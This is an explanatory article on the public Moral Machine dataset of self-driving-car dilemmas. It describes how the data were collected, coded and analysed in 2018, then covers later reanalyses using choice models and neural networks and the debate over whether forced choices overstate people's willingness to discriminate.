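# The Moral Machine dataset: its public release and what other researchers made of it

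## What was released and how the original team analysed it

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. In every dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill one group of characters, or swerve and kill another. A team based at the MIT Media Lab opened the site on 23 June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions by 20 December 2017. The team published the article in *Nature* in October 2018 and released the anonymised responses with it. Other researchers have since fitted their own models to the data, disputed the team's interpretation, and used the responses to test voting procedures and language models.

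### How the experiment worked

A session consisted of 13 dilemmas involving 20 possible characters: plain adult men and women, elderly people, a boy and a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, large people, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each group in a dilemma had between one and five characters. Twelve of the dilemmas tested the characters' species, age, gender, fitness, social status and number, with two dilemmas for each attribute. The thirteenth was entirely random.

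The software used different rules to generate each kind of dilemma. For gender, it selected up to five female characters and put their male counterparts on the other side, so a girl faced a boy and a female doctor faced a male doctor. For number, it gave both sides the same characters, then added more to one side. It chose these extras from the full set of characters, so the additional life in a "more lives" dilemma could be a cat's.

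Three further attributes described the situation rather than the characters: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether a group was inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing on green, on red or without a signal. The software varied these at random in the twelve structured dilemmas. Together the nine attributes allow about 26 million different dilemmas, spread very unevenly across the recipes. Awad and colleagues calculate in their supplement that the number recipe yields more than 1.1 million distinct line-ups of characters, the gender recipe 791, and the age and fitness recipes only 461 each.

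Users had to choose one of the two outcomes and could not ask the car to treat both groups equally. The dilemmas appeared as pictures, with a button that opened a written description. After the thirteenth dilemma, the site showed users a summary of their choices beside the average of everyone else's. From October 2016 it also offered an optional survey on age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. The survey included sliders for users to indicate how much each of the nine attributes mattered to them. The team left these slider answers out of the 2018 article and published them in 2020.

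### What the team released

The data statement in the *Nature* article covers individual responses, country-level figures and the code behind the published charts. It says the data "can be used beyond replication to answer follow-up research questions". The files are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research materials. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) points to that repository and gives the quoted sentence as the licence. The sentence permits further research but does not mention redistribution or commercial use. The website also had a separate "Classic" mode, which showed three traditional trolley problems. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, includes the Classic responses and notes that they come with no licensing information.

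The article's link may not work because it uses Google's discontinued goo.gl link shortener. Google first planned to switch off all goo.gl links in August 2025. According to *We're updating our plans for goo.gl links* (2025), it then decided to deactivate only those that had shown no activity in late 2024, so the article's link should still work if anyone followed it during that period. *Moral Machine*, the project page of Iyad Rahwan, one of the lead authors, also has a separate "data and code" link beside the article.

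Some researchers worked with extracts of the responses before the public release. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did so in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, as did Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. Both papers had co-authors from the Moral Machine team. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the public files and treats each country as one voter. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas and those whose fitted model predicts less than half of the choices correctly, which leaves 137 countries.

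### One dilemma in the file

Each dilemma takes up two rows, one for each outcome, and each row has 41 columns. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) reproduces the team's column descriptions, which include a worked example from a user in the United States. A car carrying a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat is heading for a barrier. If it swerves, it will kill five pedestrians crossing on green, who are the same four characters plus a male athlete.

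| Column | Passengers' row | Pedestrians' row | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseID | 2224g4ytARX4QT5rB | 2224g4ytARX4QT5rB | Links the two rows |
| ScenarioOrder | 7 | 7 | Seventh dilemma of the session |
| Intervention | 0 | 1 | 0: this group dies if the car stays; 1: if it swerves |
| Barrier | 1 | 0 | 1: passengers; 0: pedestrians |
| CrossingSignal | 0 | 1 | 0: no signal applies; 1: green; 2: red |
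| AttributeLevel | Less | More | This group's side of the tested attribute |
| NumberOfCharacters | 4 | 5 | Size of the group |
| MaleAthlete | 0 | 1 | One of 20 character counts |
| Saved | 1 | 0 | 1: the user spared this group |

The user chose to swerve, so the four passengers live and the five pedestrians die. In the last column, 1 means the group was spared. The team reversed the website's coding for the release, because people had chosen their preferred outcome by clicking on a picture of the group that would die. The "Man" column counts only plain adult men and leaves out male doctors, male athletes and boys.

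Anyone who wants one row per dilemma has to match the rows by ResponseID. Some rows have no partner because the team filtered outcomes individually, which could remove one half of a dilemma and leave the other.

The dataset has two columns that label the attribute a dilemma was meant to test. At first the site did not store this attribute, so the team later wrote code to infer it from the characters and put the results in the column ScenarioType. A random dilemma that happens to pit children against adults can therefore be labelled "Age". The second column, ScenarioTypeStrict, holds the label that the site itself recorded, but it is empty for the early dilemmas. For its own charts the team required both columns to agree, which, taken literally, also excludes every early dilemma. The "Social Value" label covers more than the effect of social status in the article. To reproduce that effect,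 a reanalyst must first remove the dilemmas with doctors, pregnant women or criminals, leaving only those with executives, homeless people and plain adults.

The team used users' IP addresses to fill in the country column but did not release them. It told users apart by browser fingerprint, a combination of technical details that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Someone who played on both a laptop and a phone would probably appear as two users, and a family sharing one computer would probably appear as one.

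Users could also play as often as they liked or leave halfway, and the full data include repeat and unfinished sessions. Frequent players therefore carry more weight. They had also seen a summary of their earlier choices, and some may have changed their answers in response. Awad and colleagues reran the analysis on each user's first completed session, and again on the sessions after which users took the survey. The effects had the same direction and order in both. The documentation mentions three response files with 21 columns in common, presumably the full data and these two subsets.

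### The average marginal component effect

The team used conjoint analysis, which varies several attributes at random and estimates how much each one affects people's choices. Randomisation separates the effect of one attribute from the others. For example, chance decided whether the young group sat in the car or stood on the crossing, so over millions of dilemmas those differences cancel out, leaving the effect of age.

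The estimate for each attribute is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the difference in the probability of being spared between two levels of the attribute, averaged over the other attributes. For age it is

AMCE = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

Suppose users face 1,000 dilemmas between a young group and an older one, and spare the young in 745. The young group's probability of being spared is 0.745 and the older group's is 0.255. The AMCE is the difference, 0.49, which is also the published estimate for age. Because users must spare exactly one group, the two probabilities add up to one, so an AMCE of 0.49 means that users spared the young in about three of every four choices. An AMCE of zero could mean that users were indifferent or that their opposing preferences cancelled out.

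The site showed dilemmas without crossing signals more often than dilemmas with them, which affects what "averaged over the other attributes" means. Suppose users spare the young 75% of the time in 800 dilemmas without signals and 60% of the time in 200 dilemmas with them. Pooling all 1,000 gives 72% and an AMCE of 0.44, while giving the two conditions equal weight gives 67.5% and an AMCE of 0.35. The team gave the conditions equal weight so that the estimates would not depend on how often the site showed signals. To do this, it weighted each response by the inverse of the probability that the design produced its condition.

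The team used only part of the data for two attributes. Passengers cannot jaywalk, so comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would have mixed the effect of being in the car with the effect of crossing legally or illegally. The team compared passengers with pedestrians only where there were no signals, and lawful with unlawful crossing only where both groups were on foot.

The method assumes that an answer does not depend on the dilemmas before it or on which outcome appeared on the left. Awad and colleagues tested the first assumption by estimating the effects separately for each of the 13 positions in a session, and the second by separating left-hand from right-hand outcomes. The differences were small and never changed the direction of an effect.

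### The results of 2018

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The weakest of the nine was the preference for inaction, at 0.06, which means users chose to stay on course about 53 times in 100. The next weakest was for pedestrians over passengers. Users also favoured women over men, the fit over the less fit, people of higher status over those of lower status, and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers. In a separate analysis of single characters, a girl's chance of being spared was 15 percentage points higher than a plain adult's, and a cat's was 16 points lower.

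Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences could serve as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics. They compared these preferences with the rules that a German government commission had proposed in 2017, one of which forbids distinctions by personal features such as age. They wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion on age but should expect a backlash if a car sacrifices children.

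The sizes of these effects depend partly on how the team paired the groups. Age dilemmas always set younger characters against older ones, and gender dilemmas female against male. Awad and colleagues note in their supplement that they had recently added a small share of dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, but had left them out of the main results. They expected that including them with equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species.

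When two young groups face each other, users spare one and kill the other, so a young group survives half the time whatever people think about age. Averaging that 0.5 with the 0.745 from the mixed dilemmas lowers the young group's probability of survival to about 0.62. The elderly group's rises to about 0.38. The AMCE therefore drops from 0.49 to roughly 0.25, even though users' preferences have not changed. Over the same enlarged set, the effects of inaction, legality and position in the car would grow, because these would be the only differences left between two similar groups. The effect of number would stay the same.

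The team gave this as a reason for leaving out the new dilemmas, since including them would make the comparison between the nine attributes unfair. That choice is defensible, and it means each attribute is measured by how people choose when that attribute separates the groups. But the 0.49 for age therefore doesn't measure how much age would matter across the accidents a car might actually have.

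The team then computed the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. This list of nine numbers is a country's preference vector. A clustering algorithm merged the countries with the most similar vectors step by step, and three large groups emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
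- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and a number of territories with French ties.

The clusters differ mostly in how strong their preferences are. The preference for the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also favour women and the fit more strongly, and their preference for humans over pets is weaker. Before clustering, the team rescaled each attribute so that countries varied by the same amount on all nine. The preference for inaction therefore counts as much as the preference for sparing humans when countries are grouped, although the first ranges only from about zero to 0.09 across countries and the second from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

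Outside data give the grouping some support. The team cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with nine cultural groups from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on international values surveys. About 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, markedly more than under random assignment. Countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to have preference vectors more similar to the US vector, with a rank correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries.

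### Who answered, and what reweighting could show

The Moral Machine's participants were people who had heard of the site and chose to visit it, not a sample drawn by the researchers. *Inside the Moral Machine*, the team's own account of the project, describes the site as "engineered to encourage sharing, and modeled on personality quizzes". Of the roughly 586,000 users who gave demographic information, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

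Awad and colleagues acknowledged that policymakers should not take such a sample as the final word, but argued that it resembles the connected, technically minded people who are likely to adopt driverless cars first. This defence works better for questions about buyers than for questions about pedestrians, who will encounter these cars whether or not they want one. A stronger defence is that no effect changed direction between men and women, older and younger users, or any of the other subgroups the team compared. For instance, both sexes preferred to spare women, and female users did so more strongly, so an excess of men would distort the size of that effect but not its direction.

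For the United States, the team also tried post-stratification, which reweights a sample so that its demographic mix matches that of a known population. They sorted the American users who had taken the survey into cells by age, gender, income and education, then compared each cell's share of users with its share of the population in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. If a cell held 1% of the users but 4% of the population, each of its answers would count four times. Of the 300 possible cells, 20 had no respondents, and these covered less than 4% of the population.

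After reweighting, only the small effect of sparing pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. The five strongest effects kept their order and roughly their size, which is fair evidence that the surplus of young men did not produce the main American results.

Post-stratification assumes, but cannot show, that a sixty-year-old woman who took the test answered as women of the same age, income and education who never visited the site would have. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The weights also left out religion and politics, because the government survey had no matching data, and they were based only on users who had volunteered for the questionnaire.

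The other 129 countries got no such check. In the worldwide averages, each country counts in proportion to its number of responses, so the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France have a large influence. The team considered weighting every country equally, which would make Luxembourg count as much as India, and weighting by population, which would let the largest countries dominate. It judged each option both justifiable and open to criticism, and left the responses unweighted.

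## Models fitted to the individual choices

The nine AMCEs describe how much each attribute matters on average, but they can't predict what people will choose in a particular dilemma. Suppose a car is heading for a man crossing on red, and could instead swerve and kill a cat crossing on green. Users generally preferred sparing humans to sparing pets, but they also preferred sparing lawful pedestrians and staying on course. The averages alone don't show whether most users would swerve.

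A choice model gives each side of a dilemma a value and turns the difference between the two values into a probability that people will spare one side. Because the model makes a prediction for every dilemma, researchers can test it by fitting it to some of the responses and checking its predictions against the rest. The share it predicts correctly is its held-out accuracy, which would be 50% for guessing.

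### Individual values and group norms

Kim and colleagues built one of the first such models before the public release. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* starts from the idea that people value characters for a few abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts as human, as female and as a doctor. The model describes each outcome by 18 features of this kind, including youth, pregnancy and crossing legally. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the value of an outcome is

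u = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w₁₈λ₁₈

where λ₁ counts how often the first feature occurs in the outcome and w₁ is the weight that the person gives it. The probability of swerving is then

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(swerve) − u(stay)))

Equal values give 50%, and an advantage of 1 for swerving gives 73%.

Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights reliably for one person. The model is therefore hierarchical. It treats each person's weights as a draw from a normal distribution centred on the average weights of a group, such as a country, and estimates the individuals and the group together. When a person's answers provide little information, their estimated weights stay close to the group average. The model also estimates how weights vary together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about one helps predict an answer about the other.

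Kim and colleagues illustrated their hierarchical model by fitting it to 1,287 choices by 99 Danish respondents. For the main test, they took the first 13 choices of 10,000 randomly selected users and drew samples of 4 to 128 people. They fitted the model to eight choices per person and predicted the other five. They compared it with two simpler models that gave everyone the same weights and a third that estimated each person's weights separately. The hierarchical model became more accurate as the sample grew, but the third model did not, because it uses nothing from other people's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's greater accuracy to both the individual weights and the shared group norm.

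They also checked the model against response times, which they had not used to fit it. Among 1,727 American users, choices took longer when the model put the probability of swerving close to 50%. This is good evidence that people found those choices difficult.

The assumption of a normal distribution is less secure. It implies that most people's values lie near the group average and few lie far from it. Two later papers examined this assumption, but neither used the Moral Machine responses.

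Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared a hierarchical Bayesian model with a neural network on simulated participants, whose average values they based roughly on the Danish estimates. They created one population with normally distributed values and five with skewed ones. The network predicted choices better when the values were skewed, even though the researchers had given the Bayesian model the correct averages and correlations. However, they generated every choice with Kim and colleagues' own formula. The result shows what happens if real people's values are skewed, but the study doesn't establish whether they are.

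Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, tested Kim and colleagues' model on data from a German virtual-reality study in which 201 people completed a series of driving dilemmas. Sivill avoided the Moral Machine data, doubting that people playing an online game took it seriously or knew they were contributing to research. The model reached 82% accuracy, and distributions that allowed for more unusual individuals improved it. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when Sivill added each participant's answers to general ethical questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Sivill takes this as support for the idea that people weigh outcomes in light of moral rules, though a simpler explanation is that the questionnaire supplied more information about each person. The paper shows that the method works on another set of dilemmas,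 but its accuracy figures do not describe Moral Machine users.

### Using a neural network to find a model's mistakes

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the released responses on a much larger scale. They kept the dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, which left 15,226,477 choices. Their models predict each choice from the dilemma alone, without information about the respondent.

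They began with three models. In the utilitarian model, the value of a side is the total value of its characters:

v(side) = Σ uᵢlᵢ

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i and uᵢ is the value of one of them. The deontological model, named after theories that judge actions by rules, ignores the characters:

v(side) = Σ λₘfₘ

Here fₘ is 1 if rule m applies to that side and 0 if it does not, and λₘ is the weight of the rule. The authors used two rules. One penalises a side if the car must swerve to save it, and the other penalises a side that is crossing on red. The hybrid model adds the two sums together. All three models then use the same formula for the choice:

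P(spare left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

In an illustrative version of the earlier example, the man is worth 0.8 and the cat 0.2, with a penalty of 1.1 for crossing on red and 0.3 for needing the car to swerve. Both penalties apply to the man.

| Model | Value of man's side | Value of cat's side | Probability of sparing the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.8 | 0.2 | 65% |
| Deontological | −1.4 | 0 | 20% |
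| Hybrid | −0.6 | 0.2 | 31% |

This dilemma appears in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the work based on 12,478,340 choices. The real hybrid model also predicted that about 31% would spare the man, but 69% did.

To find such mistakes systematically, the authors trained a neural network on the same information. The hybrid model has 22 parameters and the network more than 3,000, so the network can combine the characters, the signal and the car's position in far more complicated ways. The network did worse than the hybrid model on small samples, and in the earlier version it did better only when trained on more than about 100,000 choices.

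The obvious way to improve a model is to look for the dilemmas where its predictions differ most from the data. The trouble is that the data contain noise. Let f be the true share of people who would choose one side, y the observed share and g the model's prediction. If the noise has variance σ², the average squared gap is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Someone who searches millions of dilemmas for the largest gaps will therefore find many where the noise is extreme and the model is fine. Comparing the model with the network's prediction, f̂, removes σ² but brings in the network's own errors. The comparison is the better guide when

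E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²] < σ²

The first term accounts for related errors in the network and the choice model, and the second is the network's squared error. With enough data, the left-hand side becomes small. The authors call their method scientific regret minimization because it corrects a model only for errors the model could have avoided.

The largest gap between predicted and actual choices in the raw data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. More than 99% of 649 respondents chose to keep the car on course and kill the four humans, whereas the choice model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 very similar dilemmas, in which only 11% to 26% of respondents chose to kill the humans.

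They describe the odd result as noise, but it can't be ordinary sampling error, because with 649 independent answers chance would typically move the percentage by no more than about two points. Repeated submissions by one person or program, or a recording fault, seem more likely causes. In another dilemma, none of 1,124 respondents killed the group on the left, although the network predicted that 44% would. Anyone who studies individual dilemmas in the released file should first check for such anomalies.

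The gaps between the choice model and the network were more informative. Many involved a human crossing on red and an animal crossing on green, as with the man and the cat. The authors therefore added a rule that favours humans whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. In the illustration, a rule worth 1.6 would raise the man's side from −0.6 to 1.0 and his chance of survival from 31% to 69%. After finding a second cluster of errors, the authors added a rule favouring the young over the old. Both rules matched attributes that the website had tested, so they added rules for the other four: gender, fitness, status and number.

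They repeated the process three more times. The second round added rules about doctors and pregnant women, and split age into finer comparisons. The last two added combinations, such as humans crossing on red in the car's path when the other side consists of animals.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six added rules | 76.0% |
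| Final choice model | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The researchers held out whole dilemmas, so the models had to predict choices for combinations that were not in the training data. Most of the accuracy comes from simple assumptions about how much each character is valued. In the earlier version, a model that valued all characters equally was 57.1% accurate. Valuing humans and animals differently raised this to 63.0%, and giving every character its own value raised it to 73.2%. The dozens of rules added later raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but they corrected large errors in particular kinds of dilemma.

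Agrawal and colleagues also give an "empirical upper bound" of 80.4%, the score from predicting the majority's answer in every dilemma. This figure is too high because it uses the same answers for prediction and testing, so a dilemma that only one person answered always counts as a correct prediction. Even so, just under a fifth of choices went against the majority in the same dilemma. No model that ignores who is answering can predict those choices, but individual weights like those of Kim and colleagues could help.

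The final model is easier to inspect than a neural network, but its weights have to be read together. A separate rule with a weight of 1.034 accounts for people's preference for humans over animals, so the individual values for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are almost equal.

### Three patterns tested on new participants

Some of the patterns found by searching a large dataset will be due to chance. The researchers therefore chose three patterns to test in new experiments and registered their predictions beforehand. They recruited 2,086 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and showed each person 28 dilemmas, including five that checked whether they were paying attention.

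In the first pattern, people on the Moral Machine spared a criminal over a dog much less often than they spared a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man over a dog, by 22 to 35 percentage points. The gap reappeared in all 18 comparisons in the new experiment, but was smaller, at 9 to 24 points. The authors call this dehumanisation, because the model fitted best when it did not give criminals the advantage over animals that it gave other humans. The choices are also consistent with a belief that criminals deserve punishment. The authors think the low value the model assigns to the criminal character already captures that belief, but their experiment did not ask people for their reasons.

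The second pattern concerned children who cross on red. When the car was heading for a boy crossing on red and an old man was in the other lane, 64% of Moral Machine users spared the boy. When an adult man was added to each side, only 52% spared the boy's side. When the light was green, adding the adults made no difference. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the law but hold an accompanying adult responsible.

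The new evidence for this is unclear. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and the authors report a successful replication. But their supplementary table shows the reverse of the original pattern, with 71% sparing the boy's side with the adult and 64% without. The column headings may be swapped, since the main text describes the original direction. The statistical test can't show which direction is correct, because it detects a difference in either one.

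The third pattern arose in dilemmas between men and women, and between athletes and large people, when there was no crossing signal. Users treated a woman in the car's path as roughly halfway between a lawful and an unlawful pedestrian, sparing her 51% of the time, close to the average of 50% for women crossing on green and on red. They spared a man in the car's path only 19% of the time, far below the corresponding average of 39%. All eight predictions about this asymmetry held in the new experiment. The authors conjecture that people assume the less valued person was crossing illegally.

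These experiments show that at least two of the patterns extend beyond the people who chose to visit the Moral Machine. But the experiments used the same kind of picture and forced choice, so they do not show whether the patterns would hold if people were asked a different question.

### Smaller subsets and country models

In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) scored 51,122 respondents on how often their choices agreed with each of six principles drawn from ethical theories. Three are utilitarian: save the most lives regardless of species, the most human lives, or the most years of human life. The other three are deontological: sacrifice the passengers before involving pedestrians; do the same but otherwise avoid swerving; and save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

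To count years of life, the authors assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone would live to 85. Saving one child therefore preserves 75 years and saving two seniors preserves 50, so the second and third principles lead to different choices in that dilemma. If both sides had the same number of years at stake, the choice would count as ambiguous under the third principle.

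The resulting profiles show which principles a user's choices agree with, but the user may not hold those principles. Sparing three lawful pedestrians over two jaywalkers, for example, agrees with several principles at once, whatever the user's reason. The scores also depend on the dilemmas, because each score is the share of all the user's choices that clearly fit a principle. Someone who always spares lawful pedestrians will still get a low score for legality if few of their dilemmas involve a difference in legality.

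The sample of 51,122 people is surprisingly small. Kuilman and colleagues kept people who had answered all 13 dilemmas and excluded those who had answered more than once. But Awad and colleagues counted 2.86 million completed sessions among 2.3 million users, or about 1.2 per user, so far more than 51,122 people probably completed exactly one. Kuilman and colleagues report starting with 1.3 million respondents, which suggests that they worked from a smaller extract. Missing rows may have reduced the number further, since a person whose data lack one half of a single dilemma has only 12 complete answers.

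Two reanalyses from 2026 select their data very differently. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimate values for individuals, so they need many answers from each person. They screen out bots and keep people with 100 to 500 responses. At 13 dilemmas per session, these people played about eight or more sessions, which makes them unusually committed users. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* fits one set of 24 weights to each country, which hides all disagreement within a country. It tests each country's model on the same choices used to fit it, so its 50% accuracy threshold removes only the worst-fitting models.

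| Work | Source of the choices | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Moral Machine, before release | First 13 choices of 10,000 users |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Moral Machine release | 15.2 million choices between pedestrians |
| Kuilman and colleagues | Moral Machine release | 51,122 people with 13 answers |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Moral Machine release | People with 100 to 500 responses |
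| *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* | Moral Machine release | 137 countries, one model each |
| Sivill | German driving simulation | 201 people |
| Wiedeman and colleagues | Computer simulation | 3,000 simulated people per population |

Other recent work simplifies the data or reuses published results. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) tests an algorithm on a subset that merges all human characters into "person", so the subset cannot be used to study age or gender. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes country scores from the Moral Machine's results website without fitting a new model to the individual choices. Those scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. Japan's score of 0.00 for sparing more people therefore means that its preference was the weakest of the 117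 countries ranked, not that Japanese users were indifferent to the number of deaths.

### What the models change in the 2018 results

The fitted models do not contradict the main preferences reported in 2018. In Agrawal and colleagues' final model, the added rules still favour humans, larger groups, the young, women and the fit. This agreement supports the original analysis but is not new evidence about people, because the models were fitted to the same responses.

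The models change what the averages mean. In the 2018 average, users stayed on course about 53% of the time. With the supplementary data from Agrawal and colleagues, readers can calculate the same figure for particular pairs of pedestrians at crossings without signals.

| Pair | Stayed when this killed the first | Stayed when this killed the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and man | 83% | 21% | 52% |
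| Old man and boy | 93% | 17% | 55% |
| Man and woman | 81% | 49% | 65% |
| Large man and male athlete | 82% | 55% | 68–69% |

Users who strongly preferred one character usually saved that character whichever way the car was heading, but the car's path mattered much more when their preference was weaker. In choices between a man and a woman, the effect of inaction was about 0.30, five times the published average.

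Part of this follows from the formula, since a fixed penalty for swerving changes the probability most when the two sides are close in value. A fixed penalty can't explain the rest, because it would change the log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up values, by the same amount for every pair. The actual change is about 0.3 for the man and the dog and 1.4 for the man and the woman. Users' reluctance to swerve therefore depended on who was in the road, which a single average for inaction can't show.

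## Surveys that let people ask for equal treatment

The models and follow-up experiments described so far kept the Moral Machine's forced choice, so someone who thought cars should ignore age had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this format makes people look more willing to discriminate than they are. *Nature* published their objection in March 2020 with a reply from the MIT team.

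Bigman and Gray put new questions to new participants rather than reanalysing the released file, so their results bear on what the Moral Machine choices mean, not on whether the team calculated its effects correctly. They illustrated the problem with an imaginary version of the site that makes users choose between Black and white people. The combined choices might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to act on it. Bigman and Gray think the same caution applies to gender, age and status.

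### Three studies with new participants

For their first study, Bigman and Gray recruited online samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, which left 2,352. Each question asked how to program self-driving cars with regard to one attribute, and the questions covered eight of the nine Moral Machine attributes, all except humans versus pets. A random half of the participants had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other half could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

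When respondents had two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. For age, the third option reduced support for saving children from 96.1% to 22.2%, and 77.3% chose equal treatment. Support for saving people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, according to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review of a book on self-driving cars. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except number, where 60.0% still wanted to save more people and 39.7% chose equal treatment.

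Bigman and Gray say that their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's. The preferences point the same way but differ in size. Moral Machine users spared women in about 56% of choices, far below the 87.7% in the two-option survey. When a question is about gender alone, even a slight preference can decide the answer, but in a Moral Machine dilemma the car's path or a red light can outweigh it.

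The "treat equally" option was flawed because it was the only one that did not mention killing. In the second study, 843 Americans therefore saw a different third option: the car should decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person is a man or a woman. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). A smaller majority chose it for age (61.1%, down from 77.3%). For lawfulness, however, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

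In the second study, 81.6% wanted to save more people and 17.9% wanted equal treatment. The supplementary table has these two numbers reversed, as Bigman confirmed to the philosophers Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), who discuss the study in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. Hölzer reads the table as printed. The corrected figures also fit Bigman and Gray's remark that lawfulness was the only substantial departure from the first study.

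In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One used only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car. This is strong evidence that they opposed using the personal features together, but weaker evidence about each feature separately. A participant who wanted to protect children but objected to ranking people by status had to accept or reject both.

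### The MIT team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) agreed that the method of asking affects the answers. They argued that each method has weaknesses, and that people may not have a single, settled set of preferences for either method to measure.

They first criticized the wording of study 1, where the third option sounds better than the other two because it omits the word "kill". It could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They saw study 2 as a halfway point between the two wordings, and noted that support for equality there was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. (The version printed in *Nature* misstates this as a fall of 16 points "to 27%".) The wording clearly matters, but it doesn't account for the large majorities that still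 favored equality on gender, fitness and status.

They also argued that Moral Machine users could have expressed a preference for equal treatment through their choices. Every dilemma involved at least two attributes, so someone who thought age should not count could ignore it and decide by another attribute. If millions of people had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

An AMCE is an average, so a small one is compatible with most people wanting equal treatment. For example, if 12% of users always saved women and the other 88% ignored gender, women would survive in 56% of the gender dilemmas, which gives the published AMCE of 0.12.

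The same arithmetic gives rough predictions for the Moral Machine from the answers in study 2. If everyone who asked for equal treatment had ignored the attribute, and everyone else had always followed their preference, the AMCE would be about 0.39 for age, at most 0.07 for gender and at most 0.15 for status. The published values are 0.49, 0.12 and 0.35. The samples differ, so the gaps for age and gender may mean little, but the published effect for status is more than twice the predicted maximum. Either the forced choice led people to express a preference they would not endorse as a rule, or the two groups of participants held very different views.

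The team's third argument relied on previously unpublished slider answers from the optional survey. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant that both should count equally. Awad and colleagues reported the final slider positions for 585,531 users.

The sliders confirmed four strong preferences from 2018: for humans, for more lives, for the young and for lawful pedestrians. In each case the answers leaned clearly to one side, and equality was not the most common answer. It was the most common answer for gender, fitness, inaction, and pedestrians versus passengers, which the team also counted as confirmation because those four effects had been weak in 2018.

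Status was the exception, because users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggested that users had shown an implicit bias in the dilemmas and would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

### How much the sliders can show

The site started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made, rather than in the middle. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that people may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier decisions. People could also have taken the starting position as a hint about what a normal answer looked like.

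Awad and colleagues stress that more than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but this is weak evidence about any particular attribute. Only 190,862 people moved the least-used slider, so about two thirds left it where the site had put it. The team also charted only the sliders that people had moved, and found the same pattern. That is a better test, but it leaves out people who wanted equal treatment and didn't move a slider because it was already at the midpoint.

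These problems push the slider answers towards the earlier choices, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than disagreement. The result for status is convincing because users moved the slider away from what their own choices implied. The result for age is less convincing because the slider's starting position already favoured the young for anyone who had mostly spared them.

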